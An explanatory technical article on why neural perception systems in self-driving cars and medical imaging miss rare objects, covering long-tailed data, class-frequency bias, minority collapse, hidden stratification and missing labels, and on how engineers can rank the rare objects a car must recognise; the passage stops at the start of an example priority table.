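# Blind Spots for Rare Objects in Learned Perception: Causes, Detection and Safety Assurance

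## What a blind spot for a rare object is

A perception system is the part of an automated machine that uses sensor data to determine which objects are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. Self-driving cars rely on neural networks for most of this. Engineers train the networks on traffic recordings in which people have labeled the objects by hand, and some objects appear in those recordings far more often than others. A network trained this way can be very good at finding cars and adult pedestrians but still fail repeatedly on strollers, wheelchairs or debris on the road.

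A blind spot is a recognisable kind of object or situation on which a perception system fails systematically. Blind spots are easy to overlook before release because objects that are rare on the road are usually rare in the test data too, so failures on them barely change the average score. The same problem occurs in medical imaging and aviation, but it is easiest to understand in driving.

### From the sensor to the brakes

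Suppose a stroller stands at the kerb ahead of a self-driving car. The cameras record its colours and outline. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, records a few points on its surface, and radar may add one or two returns, each with a measured speed. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used public driving dataset of the same name, describes cars with six cameras, five radars and one lidar each. The sensors complement one another because camera images are better for identifying an object and lidar is better for locating it.

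A detector is a model that locates objects in this data and outputs a box for each, with a class, such as car or stroller, and a confidence score. The classes come from a fixed label set, which lists every category the model can output. If that list has no entry for strollers, the detector can at best box a stroller as something else, perhaps a pedestrian. Otherwise it outputs nothing and treats the stroller as background. Engineers also choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it, such as a stroller box that scores 0.25 when the threshold is 0.3.

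The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links them over time into a single record of the stroller, with its past positions and speed. Under the nuScenes rules, a detector may use only the last half second of sensor data, while a tracker may use all the data since the recording began. A prediction module then estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which presents another large public driving dataset, describes these forecasts as the main input to motion planning. An object that the detector misses is therefore usually missing from every later stage. Some newer systems use one network to learn the car's path directly from sensor data, which makes it harder to tell where an object was lost.

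In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, wrong classifications of a pedestrian led to wrong predictions of her path. On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's developmental driving system struck a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her roughly six seconds before the impact and lidar soon after, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. For the next five seconds, the system alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it assumed that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the car's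 own direction. It did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, and by then it was too late to brake safely.

Scarce training data may have played no part in this. The software could label someone a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the investigators its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's estimate of its own fix, but it is consistent with the rest of the account, in which the software misinterpreted adequate sensor data.

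The crash also bears on how serious it is to mislabel an object. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, a study of detectors on rare classes, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) argue that labelling a child as an adult is better than not detecting the child at all. This seems right when both labels lead to roughly the same forecast of how the object will move, but it is much less reassuring when the forecasts differ. In Tempe, the labels stood for things that move quite differently.

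### Recall, precision and average precision

Recall is the share of real objects that the system finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. In a test with ten strollers, for example, a detector might output five stroller boxes at a threshold of 0.5, four of them correct, so recall is 40% and precision is 80%. At 0.2, it might output 21 boxes, seven of them correct. Recall rises to 70%, but two-thirds of the boxes are now false, and a car that brakes for all of them is also unsafe.

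Average precision (AP) combines the whole range of thresholds into one score for one class. An evaluator moves the threshold from high to low, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone also has to decide when a box counts as correct. Caesar and colleagues count a match when the centre of the box lies within a set distance of the object's true centre on the ground, and they repeat the calculation for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They leave out the part of the curve where recall or precision is below 10%, and a class that never gets above that level scores zero. The headline number is the mean over all scored classes *C* and all distances *D*:

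$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D} \text{AP}_{c,d}$$

Every class in *C* has equal weight in this mean, however few examples it has. A class outside *C* has no weight at all.

### Few examples, a hidden variant, or no label

Three different situations can lie behind a failure on a rare object, and they need different remedies.

The object may belong to a rare class, which is in the label set but has few training examples. Strollers are a rare class in nuScenes, where annotators labeled them separately. Possible remedies are collecting more examples or training in a way that makes better use of the existing ones. Because the class has its own label and score, anyone who checks the score can see the failure.

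The rare object may instead be a hidden variant, an unusual member of a common class. If the label set has a single class for pedestrians, the results don't separate children from adults. Somebody has to suspect the problem and split the data before work on the model can start.

The object may also have no label, such as an unfamiliar animal or a piece of cargo that nobody thought to include in the list of classes. Adding examples of known classes does not help much here, so the car needs some way to respond to an obstacle it cannot classify.

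*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines corner cases by the training data: an input *x* with label *y* is a corner case if its probability under the training distribution is close to zero, *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0. New objects can meet this definition as unknown variants of known categories or as members of unknown categories. The paper adds that a case stops being a corner case once data of that kind enter the training set, but this doesn't guarantee good performance on rare classes. In the revised version of *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023), Ma, Peri and colleagues retrained a 2026 detector on all the nuScenes classes. It scored 79.8 on the common classes and 9.2 on the rare ones, which had very few examples in the training data.

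### The long tail in two driving datasets

A dataset has a long tail when a few classes hold most of the data and many others have few examples each. The usual measure is the imbalance factor, the number of examples of the most common class divided by that of the rarest. Peri and colleagues give an imbalance factor of about 1,670 for the 18 classes in nuScenes and about 2,500 for the 26 classes in Argoverse 2. For comparison, they cite 500 for iNaturalist, a well-known long-tailed image dataset.

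These figures depend a good deal on the list of classes. Caesar and colleagues report a ratio of about 10,000 for the same nuScenes data over all 23 annotated classes, because their list separates ambulances, the rarest class, from police cars. For KITTI, an older driving dataset with a much shorter list, they give a ratio of 36. The Argoverse 2 figure is also hard to reconcile with the dataset's own description. Wilson and colleagues state that each of the 26 classes has at least 6,000 boxes, so an imbalance factor of 2,500 would require at least 15 million boxes in the most common class, but their other numbers imply roughly 11 million in the whole dataset. Peri and colleagues may have counted only the training portion. It is safest to read both imbalance factors as orders of magnitude.

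Box counts also make the rare classes look better represented than they are. The nuScenes annotators marked each object twice a second in 20-second scenes, so a single object can account for about 40 boxes. The 1,072 stroller boxes could come from as few as 27 strollers, and the 49 ambulance boxes from as few as two ambulances.

The standard nuScenes benchmark, the public contest where researchers compare detectors, scores only 10 classes, drawn from the 23 annotated ones. Eight carry over unchanged. Caesar and colleagues formed the other two by merging adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian" and two types of bus into "bus". They dropped the remaining nine annotated classes. The counts below come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card (a summary sheet for a dataset).

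| Annotated class | Boxes | Scored in the benchmark as |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | car |
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| Pushable or pullable object | 24,605 | not scored |
| Debris | 3,016 | not scored |
| Stroller | 1,072 | not scored |
| Wheelchair | 503 | not scored |
| Ambulance | 49 | not scored |

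Caesar and colleagues say they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations because some classes had only a handful. The concern is fair, since a score based on two ambulances means very little. But the cut-off does not explain why they also removed pushable and pullable objects, a class that includes shopping carts, luggage and trash cans and has more boxes than several classes they kept.

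The choice matters because researchers build detectors to do well on the benchmark. A model trained on its ten classes has no stroller class, so the stroller goes from being a rare class in the annotations to being an object with no label. The child becomes a hidden variant. Changing the label set can therefore move an object from one of the three situations to another. Wilson and colleagues tried to improve on this with Argoverse 2, where 26 of the 30 annotated classes count towards the score. They named strollers and wheelchairs as objects that researchers could not evaluate with earlier datasets.

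### How an average hides a failure

Take a test set of 10,000 objects, of which 9,900 are common and 100 are rare. The detector finds 98% of the common objects and 20% of the rare ones:

- common objects found: 0.98 × 9,900 = 9,702
- rare objects found: 0.20 × 100 = 20
- overall recall: 9,722 / 10,000 = 97.2%

A reader who sees only the overall recall of 97.2% has no reason to suspect that the detector misses four rare objects in five. Overall recall changes little with performance on rare objects. It would be 97.0% if the detector missed all of them and 98.0% if it found them as reliably as common ones. Counting errors does not help either, because the detector misses 198 common objects and only 80 rare ones, so an engineer who starts with the largest group of errors will work on the common objects.

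Averaging over classes instead of objects reveals the failure, since the mean of 98% and 20% is 59%. But this works only for classes that have a separate score. In the nuScenes counts, children make up less than 1% of the four groups that the benchmark merges into "pedestrian". A detector could miss every child, find everybody else, and still reach 99.1% recall on pedestrians. Publishing a separate score for each class also doesn't guarantee that researchers will use it. KITTI's public rankings had separate scores, but Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) observe in *nuScenes Revisited* that most papers simply compared their results on cars.

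### Random misses and physical blind areas

A detector has a blind spot when its misses are correlated. All detectors miss some objects, so a single missed stroller proves little. Suppose a detector has 20% recall on strollers and processes ten images as the car approaches one. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one detection would be 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. But the detector might instead find one design of stroller every time and four equally common designs never. Its recall would still be 20%, but it would miss four in five strollers in all ten images. More images would not help, because the cause of the miss is the same in each. Caesar and colleagues had a similar concern when they added a tracking measure for the longest period during which the system loses an object, reasoning that many short gaps may be more acceptable than one gap of several seconds.

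Drivers use "blind spot" differently, to mean the area their mirrors do not cover. Self-driving cars have such areas too, behind a parked van or beyond the range of the lidar, and training cannot make a detector find an object that left no trace in the sensor data. Benchmarks mostly ignore this problem. nuScenes excludes every box that contains no lidar or radar points, on the grounds that the object was probably hidden or far away, so 98% recall on nuScenes would mean finding 98% of the objects that at least one of these sensors had reached. The nuScenes cars also carried extra lidars to cover the areas close to the vehicle, but Fong and colleagues explain that data-quality problems prevented the release of those recordings.

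The border between the two is not sharp. According to Peri and colleagues, a stroller returns so few lidar points that even people struggle to recognise one in lidar data alone. A camera image from the same moment may show it plainly. A reasonable check is whether a person with all the sensor data could find the object. If so, the fault lies in the model or its training. Otherwise, the remedy has to come from better sensors or from the way the car drives. Schmidt and colleagues class these situations separately as observability cases, and give the example of a rule to drive slowly past parked cars because a child may step out.

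## Why training produces errors on rare categories

When a person can find a stroller in the sensor data but the detector cannot, the cause is usually in training. Having few training examples can cause errors in several ways, which need different fixes. A detector may have learned what strollers look like but still score them lower than adults, which an engineer can often fix without new images. If it never learned what strollers look like, it needs more examples of them. Sometimes the problem is in the labels or the lidar, and then more recordings of the same kind help little.

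### How class frequency gets into the score

A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer, called the classifier, combines the features into one raw score per class, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong these probabilities are. For each training example, it equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all examples.

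Frequency comes in through that average. Suppose that 600 patches in the training images look almost identical, and that 500 of them show adults and 100 show strollers. The average loss on these patches is lowest when the network outputs 1/6 for "stroller", which is the share that strollers actually have. In general, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out, an optimal network gives class *y* a probability that follows this rule for an image *x*:

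$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(x \mid y)\, P_{\text{train}}(y)$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the image, or how likely class *y* is to produce an image like this one. The second is the share of training examples in that class.

Now take a common class with 1,000 examples for every example of a rare class, and an image that favours the rare class by 200 to 1. With only these two classes in play, the odds and the probability of the rare class are

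$$\frac{200}{1}\times\frac{1}{1000}=\frac{1}{5}, \qquad P(\text{rare}\mid x)=\frac{1/5}{1+1/5}=\frac{1}{6}$$

If a common class is 1,000 times as frequent as a rare one, image evidence of 200 to 1 for the rare class still gives it a probability of only about 17%. A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.3 would discard this box. The evidence would have to be about 430 to 1 to reach the threshold, and more than 1,000 to 1 to make the rare class more probable than the common one. The nuScenes annotations contain about 414 adults for every wheelchair, so evidence of 200 to 1 for a wheelchair over an adult would give the wheelchair a probability of about 33%.

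If the road has the same mix of objects as the training set and all errors are equally serious, "common class" is the best guess, so the network's 1/6 is not a mistake. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) describes the problem as a mismatch between long-tailed training data and a test in which every class counts equally. For a car, the mismatch is mainly in how serious the errors are, because overlooking a wheelchair is much worse than braking for something mistaken for one. The mix of objects can also vary by place, since wheelchairs are more common outside a hospital than in the dataset as a whole.

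Real networks are not optimal, so the calculation is only a guide to the size of the bias. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies a network has effectively learned can differ from the counts in its training set, and estimates the learned frequencies from the network's predictions. The bias is still recognisable in the errors. The rare class often has the second-highest score or scores just below the threshold, and the confusions run in one direction, so the network labels many wheelchairs as adults but hardly any adults as wheelchairs. Several corrections for rare classes therefore add a constant to the rare class's raw score (log 1,000, or about 6.9, in the example), which recovers many of the misses.

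### Gradients, weights and minority collapse

The same imbalance also affects what the classifier learns. Each training step lowers the loss by moving against its gradient. For the raw score of the stroller class, that gradient is *p* − 1 if the example is a stroller and *p* if it is anything else, where *p* is the predicted probability of a stroller. Every stroller therefore pushes the stroller score up, and every other object pushes it down. *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* (2020) points out that background patches also push it down, and that rare classes can be overwhelmed as a result.

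Raw counts overstate the imbalance between positive and negative examples, because most negatives are easy. LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 object categories, has about 1.3 million labelled objects, so a category with ten of them has some 130,000 negative examples for each positive one. But a car to which the detector already gives a stroller probability of 0.0001 adds almost nothing to the gradient for the stroller category. Tan, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Equalization Loss v2*, therefore added up the gradients over a whole training run. The ratio of positive to negative gradients was close to 1 for common categories and close to 0 for rare ones.

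They then changed the balance without changing the images. They started with Mask R-CNN, a standard detector. In LVIS, a category is rare if it appears in at most ten training images and frequent if it appears in more than 100. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it.

| Change to training | AP, rare | AP, frequent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Separate score for "any object at all" | 1.9 | 28.3 |
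| Weaker negative gradients | 7.3 | 27.6 |
| Stronger positive gradients | 14.9 | 28.6 |

No row used extra images, so at least 15 points of the original deficit did not come from a lack of data. Too little training time or capacity does not explain the deficit either. The standard version reached only 2.0 on rare categories after three times as much training, and a larger network trained for equally long reached 1.6.

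Part of the effect is visible in the classifier's weights. Each class has its own weight vector, and the vector's length, called its norm, scales the class's raw score. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that classes with more training images end up with larger norms, so the classifier assigns a wider range of images to them. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) treats the same pattern as a source of bias in detectors. To find out how much of the problem lies in the last layer, Kang and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only the classifier, sampling all classes equally. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% for classes with fewer than 20 images and fell from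 65.9% to 61.5% for classes with more than 100. The original classifier had evidently left unused a good deal of what the frozen layers had learned about the rare classes.

In extreme cases the classifier stops distinguishing rare classes from one another. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this from theory before they observed it, in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They reduced the network to its last layer, treated each example's features as numbers that training could set freely, and capped the overall size of the features and weights. In practice, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, has a similar effect to this cap. When all *K* classes are equally common, the best solution spreads their weight vectors as far apart as possible, with a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1) between any two, or an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes. As the imbalance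 grows, the rare classes' vectors move closer together, and beyond a certain level of imbalance they coincide.

Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. Common classes supply nearly all of the loss, so training uses the limited weights to separate those classes. A detector in this state gives "stroller" and "wheelchair" the same score for every input. In experiments with small image classifiers trained on seven common classes and three rare ones, one network collapsed at an imbalance ratio of 3,000 on pictures of clothing and 5,000 on small photographs. nuScenes has an imbalance factor of about 1,670, which is of the same order, but the comparison is loose because the threshold for collapse depends on the number of classes and the strength of the weight decay.

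Another experiment by Fang and colleagues separates the effect of imbalance from that of scarcity. They kept each rare class at five or six training images and enlarged only the common classes, from the same number of images to a thousand times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, in one case to 5.5%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Collapse is easy to check for because it also shows up in the training set. A collapsed network gives all the rare classes equal scores, so it cannot correctly label even the rare examples it was trained on. If accuracy is poor on the strollers in the training data, an engineer should look at the loss before ordering more recordings.

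The effect of class imbalance depends on how the loss averages over examples. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove that when the loss is averaged within each class first and then across classes, the best solution has the same even spacing as for balanced data, however unequal the class sizes are. They also show that classes with no training examples all share a single weight vector, so adding "ambulance" to the label set without any pictures of ambulances gains nothing.

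Their result concerns the lowest possible training loss, though, and is little guide to performance on new images. Fang and colleagues had tried a similar approach, repeating the rare images in training. Repetition helped, in one case raising accuracy on the rare classes from 15% to 41%, but the highest rate, which would have made all classes equally large, never gave the best result. Copies restore the balance but add no information about what else a rare object can look like.

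### Too few examples to generalise

When Kang and colleagues rebalanced their classifier, the accuracy gap between the most common and rarest classes fell from 58 points to about 35. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from having too few examples. Ten images of strollers, for instance, may show only three designs, all unfolded and all from the side. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) reports that when training adjusts the whole network, the features of training examples from the same class move close together, but those of new images from rare classes stay widely scattered. The network has fitted its training examples without learning how much the rare classes vary.

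Vitaly Feldman proposed a theory of this problem in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). He models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as folded strollers seen from behind, many of them individually very rare. Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples, and 5% of everything the system will encounter belongs to 5,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. Each of these subpopulations appears once on average, but by chance about 37% appear exactly once, another 37% never appear, and the rest appear more than once.

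When a training example is the only one of its kind, a network can either treat it as noise or memorise it, which means fitting its label even though nothing else in the data supports that label. A network that treats such examples as noise will tend to fail on all the kinds that appear only once in the training data, which make up 37% of 5%, or about 1.8%, of future inputs. Some of these examples are useless to memorise, because they are mislabelled or come from kinds so rare that they will never return, but training cannot distinguish them from the useful ones. Feldman argues that when the tail is heavy enough, memorising all the single examples gives the lowest expected error that any method can achieve.

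Measures that limit memorisation therefore reduce accuracy most on rare kinds. These measures include strong weight decay, and automatic data cleaning if it deletes the examples that a network finds hardest to fit. Minority collapse is an especially bad case, because a collapsed network fails to fit the examples it would need to memorise. Experiments in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, 2020) also support this. Removing the most strongly memorised images from training sets reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. However, memorisation helps only with objects that resemble the memorised one, and it does nothing for the 37% of kinds that never appeared.

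This failure shows up as high accuracy on the rare examples in the training set and low accuracy on new ones, which is the opposite of minority collapse. Adding a few recordings of different strollers helps noticeably, but duplicating existing examples does little.

### Shortcuts and hidden variants

A class can have plenty of examples and still contain a variant that the model has hardly learned. The standard example from chest X-rays is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and many X-rays in hospital archives come from patients who already have one. The drain appears as a bright, distinct line that is easier to see than the faint edge of a partly collapsed lung.

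*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined the consequences for a model that detects pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed the test images of a large public dataset and found a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, in about 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model was weakest on untreated patients, who are the ones in need of a diagnosis.

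This can happen because of how the gradients change during training. A network that detected only drains would already find about four in five of the positive cases. Once it gives those cases a high probability, their gradients shrink towards zero, and only the remaining fifth still train it to detect the faint edge of the lung. Learning a feature that works for most of a class therefore weakens the training signal for a feature that works for the whole class. This is an example of "hidden stratification", in which a class contains unlabelled subgroups with very different performance.

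Untreated pneumothorax was rare in the dataset, though it is not rare in emergency departments, and counting examples per class would not have revealed the problem. The same problem arises for children in nuScenes if a detector relies on adult height to recognise pedestrians. Exposing a shortcut requires guessing the cue, then either comparing cases with and without it or editing it out of the image to see whether the score drops.

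### Missing and mistaken labels

Unlike an image classifier, a detector has to decide whether an object is present as well as name it, which makes it sensitive to missing labels. During training, it examines many regions of each image and treats every region without a labelled box as background. If a stroller is clearly visible but has no box, the training step lowers the score of every object class at that spot.

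The ten benchmark classes of nuScenes leave out strollers, wheelchairs and shopping carts. Shopping carts appear many times in the training data, and each time, any detector trained on these classes is rewarded for reporting nothing.

Incomplete labelling has a milder version of the same effect. The loss is lowest when the score for a given appearance equals the share of such objects that have a label. If annotators labelled only one stroller in five, the best score for a perfectly clear stroller would be 0.2, and a threshold of 0.3 would remove it. LVIS has 1,203 categories, so its annotators could not check every image for every category. As Tan and colleagues explain, each image comes with a list of categories known to be present and a list of those known to be absent, and the evaluation ignores detections of categories on neither list. This keeps missing labels from distorting the test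 score, but they can still distort training unless the training software also uses the lists.

Annotators also make mistakes, and a low error rate on a common class can make a large share of a rare class's labels wrong. nuScenes has about 100 adult boxes for every child box, so if annotators had labelled 1% of the adults as children, about half of the boxes in the child class would be wrong. Labelling 1% of the children as adults would have almost no effect on the adult class. These 1% error rates are hypothetical and were not measured in nuScenes.

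An engineer can spot both problems by reviewing the detector's most confident false alarms in a rare class. If many of them are real objects that nobody labelled, the detector is more accurate than its score indicates, and the engineer should correct the labels before trying to improve the detector.

### Too few lidar points

More data and better labels cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded. For example, a lidar might have 32 beams spaced 1.33 degrees apart vertically and take a reading every one-third of a degree as it turns. At 10 metres, neighbouring readings are about 23 centimetres apart vertically and 6 centimetres apart horizontally, so a stroller one metre tall and half a metre wide returns about 37 points. At 30 metres, both gaps are three times as wide, and the stroller returns only about four points.

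Four lidar points roughly show an object's size and position, but a trash can, a crouching child and a fire hydrant might all return similar points. Weak evidence also worsens the bias towards frequent classes. nuScenes has about 194 adults for every stroller, so if four points favour a stroller over an adult by 2 to 1, the formula above gives the stroller a probability of about 1%. The detector then reports a confident "adult", or nothing if neither class scores highly enough. The weak evidence from sparse lidar points is one reason to combine lidar with cameras.

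Plotting recall against the number of lidar points on the object distinguishes this cause from the others. If recall is good for strollers with 40 points but drops sharply below ten, the sensor is the main limit. If the detector also misses strollers with 40 points, the cause must be in training.

### Models pretrained on the web

Vision-language models learn from hundreds of millions of images and captions collected from the web, and users can ask them about objects that no driving dataset labels. Early studies suggested, however, that web data has a long tail of its own. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), counted how often various concepts appeared in five pretraining datasets and compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of 34 models, meaning their accuracy without further training on the task. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant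 amount each time the number of examples was multiplied by a fixed factor. If ten times as many images add ten points, going from 40% to 60% takes a hundred times as many. Parashar, Lin and colleagues found a similar relationship in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They also showed that replacing a class name with a synonym more common in web captions improved accuracy on the same images.

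Many vision-language models use contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matching items together and pushes the others apart. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse occurs in contrastive learning too, once a single class is dominant enough. Web captions don't fall into separate classes, so the proof at most suggests that the same happens in vision-language models.

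A model may answer a question about an image wrongly because it fails to recognise the object, or because it recognises the object but lacks the fact that the question asks for. Frequency studies do not distinguish between these errors. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated them in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For each image, they asked the model whether it showed the correct entity and then whether it showed each of three similar entities. A model passed if it answered yes to the first question and no to the other three. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the entity's name included.

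| Outcome, range over four models | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the entity | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, answered only once given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it, still answered wrongly | 51–64% | 37–38% |

On these questions, the models' errors came more often from lacking factual knowledge than from failing to recognize the object. This does not mean that recognition is nearly solved. The test supplied the correct name, and a model that would never produce "stroller" unprompted may well answer yes when asked whether a picture shows one. Vo and colleagues had also discarded every question that any of the models could answer from a blank image, which left a harder set. A car also has to recognize an object first, and factual knowledge then matters mostly for predicting what the object might do, such as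 whether a loose horse is likely to bolt.

A model can also recognise a hazard but leave it out because the prompt was about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios that each combined a lung nodule with a life-threatening second finding. When Shin asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the second finding almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the rate fell to between 8% and 53%. When told to report only the nodule, all four models followed the instruction and never reported the second finding. The work-up result is more worrying, because a doctor who asked for a work-up would still want to know about a collapsed lung.

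Stronger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 left out the second finding in every usable answer to the focused request, although there were only nine usable pairs, while Claude Opus 4.8 still reported it in at least 83% of cases. Shin found a similar effect with images. When asked to count the ribs in a chest image, two models never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto the lung, and two others mentioned it about half the time. The effect was weaker in the 36 driving scenarios, where the focused request was to report the status of the vehicle ahead. Shin attributes this to more conspicuous hazards. These scenarios were written descriptions, so they do not show how a model would respond to a camera feed. In the radiology cases, a simple remedy was to have a second model reread each case with an open question about omissions. It recovered every missing finding but raised a false alert in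 12% of the cases that had none.

### When rarity does not predict failure

A model could omit the hazards in Shin's scenarios even if they were common, and the X-ray model failed on a variant within a class that had many training examples. Some rare classes, however, cause little trouble. Kang and colleagues tested their rebalanced classifiers on iNaturalist, which has photographs of 8,142 species, and accuracy was about the same for species with fewer than 20 training images as for those with more than 100. Related species look similar, so a network can probably reuse what it learned from the common ones, and the photographer has usually put the animal or plant in the middle of the picture. A network that has to detect a stroller 30 metres away can't rely on similar common classes or on the object being centred in the image.

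A category that is rare in one dataset may not be rare in another. In *ExpAlign*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used no LVIS images to train an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever a text prompt names. On a small LVIS validation set, it scored 36.2 AP on the rare categories and 37.4 on the frequent ones. An object that appears in only a few LVIS images can be common in the detector's own training data, so the LVIS label "rare" may not apply to it there.

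On the full validation set, the same detector scored 24.8 on rare categories and 33.4 on frequent ones. This larger gap is probably a better estimate than the near-tie on the small validation set, which contains few examples of any rare category. It is still far smaller than the gap between 0.0 and 27.4 that Tan and colleagues found for a standard detector trained on LVIS itself.

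## Deciding which rare objects the system must recognise

A team cannot collect data and run tests for every kind of object, so it needs a prioritised list of the ones that matter. Engineers cannot choose these objects by frequency alone, because rare classes differ in how hard they are to recognise and in how much harm a mistake can cause. A detector that cannot name a garden gnome endangers nobody, but if it mistakes a school bus with its stop arm out for an ordinary bus, the car may drive past while children are crossing the road.

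### Drawing up the list

The list of objects starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash, the ODD of Uber's test cars in that area covered mapped urban and rural roads but not highways, speeds up to 45 mph, day and night, and most weather except heavy rain and snow. An engineer can take each condition and list what a car might meet under it. Uber could reasonably have left snowploughs off its list, but not a person crossing a 45 mph road at night.

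Traffic law adds objects that require a particular response from the driver, such as ambulances on a call, police officers directing traffic and, in many places, pedestrians with a white cane. Class names are often too coarse to capture these requirements. Drivers in the US have to stop for a school bus only when its red lights are flashing, and they can treat an officer standing on the pavement like any other pedestrian. A useful entry therefore gives the object and its state, such as "officer directing traffic" or "cones closing a lane". The law also describes how people ought to behave, so a list based on it alone could easily omit people who cross where crossing is illegal.

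Crash records show what people actually do and are the best source on how badly each kind of collision injures them. But most records concern human drivers, who rarely fail to recognise a stroller. Like a merged class, a police form with a single box for "pedestrian" also does not distinguish wheelchair users. A developer's own crash records are usually too short to help much. According to the NTSB, Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. One of the objects it hit, a bent bicycle-lane bollard sticking out into the lane, certainly belongs on the list.

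Fleet logs contain far more events, including hard braking, interventions by safety drivers and requests for remote help. Uber's operators could also tag events on a tablet, such as coming across a stopped school bus. Waymo used field monitoring to find the first known case of a fault that made its driverless taxis drive past stopped school buses, as described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The police had issued no citation for that event. If the detector never reported an object and nothing happened afterwards, automatic logs contain no entry for it, so somebody also has to look through a random sample of the raw recordings.

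All of these sources can miss people who seldom appear in traffic data. The wheelchair boxes in nuScenes, for instance, may show only a few different people. Few recorded crashes with wheelchair users could mean that drivers avoid them well, or that the local pavements are so bad that wheelchair users stay away. Developers can address this by asking the people concerned. Some wheelchair users push themselves backwards with their feet, and a prediction module that expects a wheelchair to move in the direction it faces would predict the opposite of their actual path. An engineer who has only seen wheelchairs pushed from behind is unlikely to think of this. Developers should also ask about mobility scooters, walking frames, handcycles and people who have fallen in the road.

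### Ranking the entries

A simple score for each entry multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{priority} = E \times R \times S$$

*E* is exposure, or how often the car meets the object in or near its path. *R* is the chance that the car responds wrongly if it detects the object but does not recognise it. *S* is severity, the expected harm from one wrong response.

People tend to forget *R*. A car should steer around a trash can whether the detector calls it a trash can, a post or an unknown obstacle, so a correct name adds little. But the car must recognise an officer directing traffic, because if it avoids hitting the officer but ignores the hand signals, it may drive into crossing traffic. To estimate *R*, an engineer can take recordings in which the object has the right label, change the label to "unknown" or to the class the detector most often confuses with it, and rerun the prediction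 and planning software. The estimate is the share of recordings in which the planned path becomes unsafe or illegal.

All the figures below are invented. Exposure is in encounters per million miles, and severity is on a scale where one death counts as 100.

| Entry | *E* | *R* | *S* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
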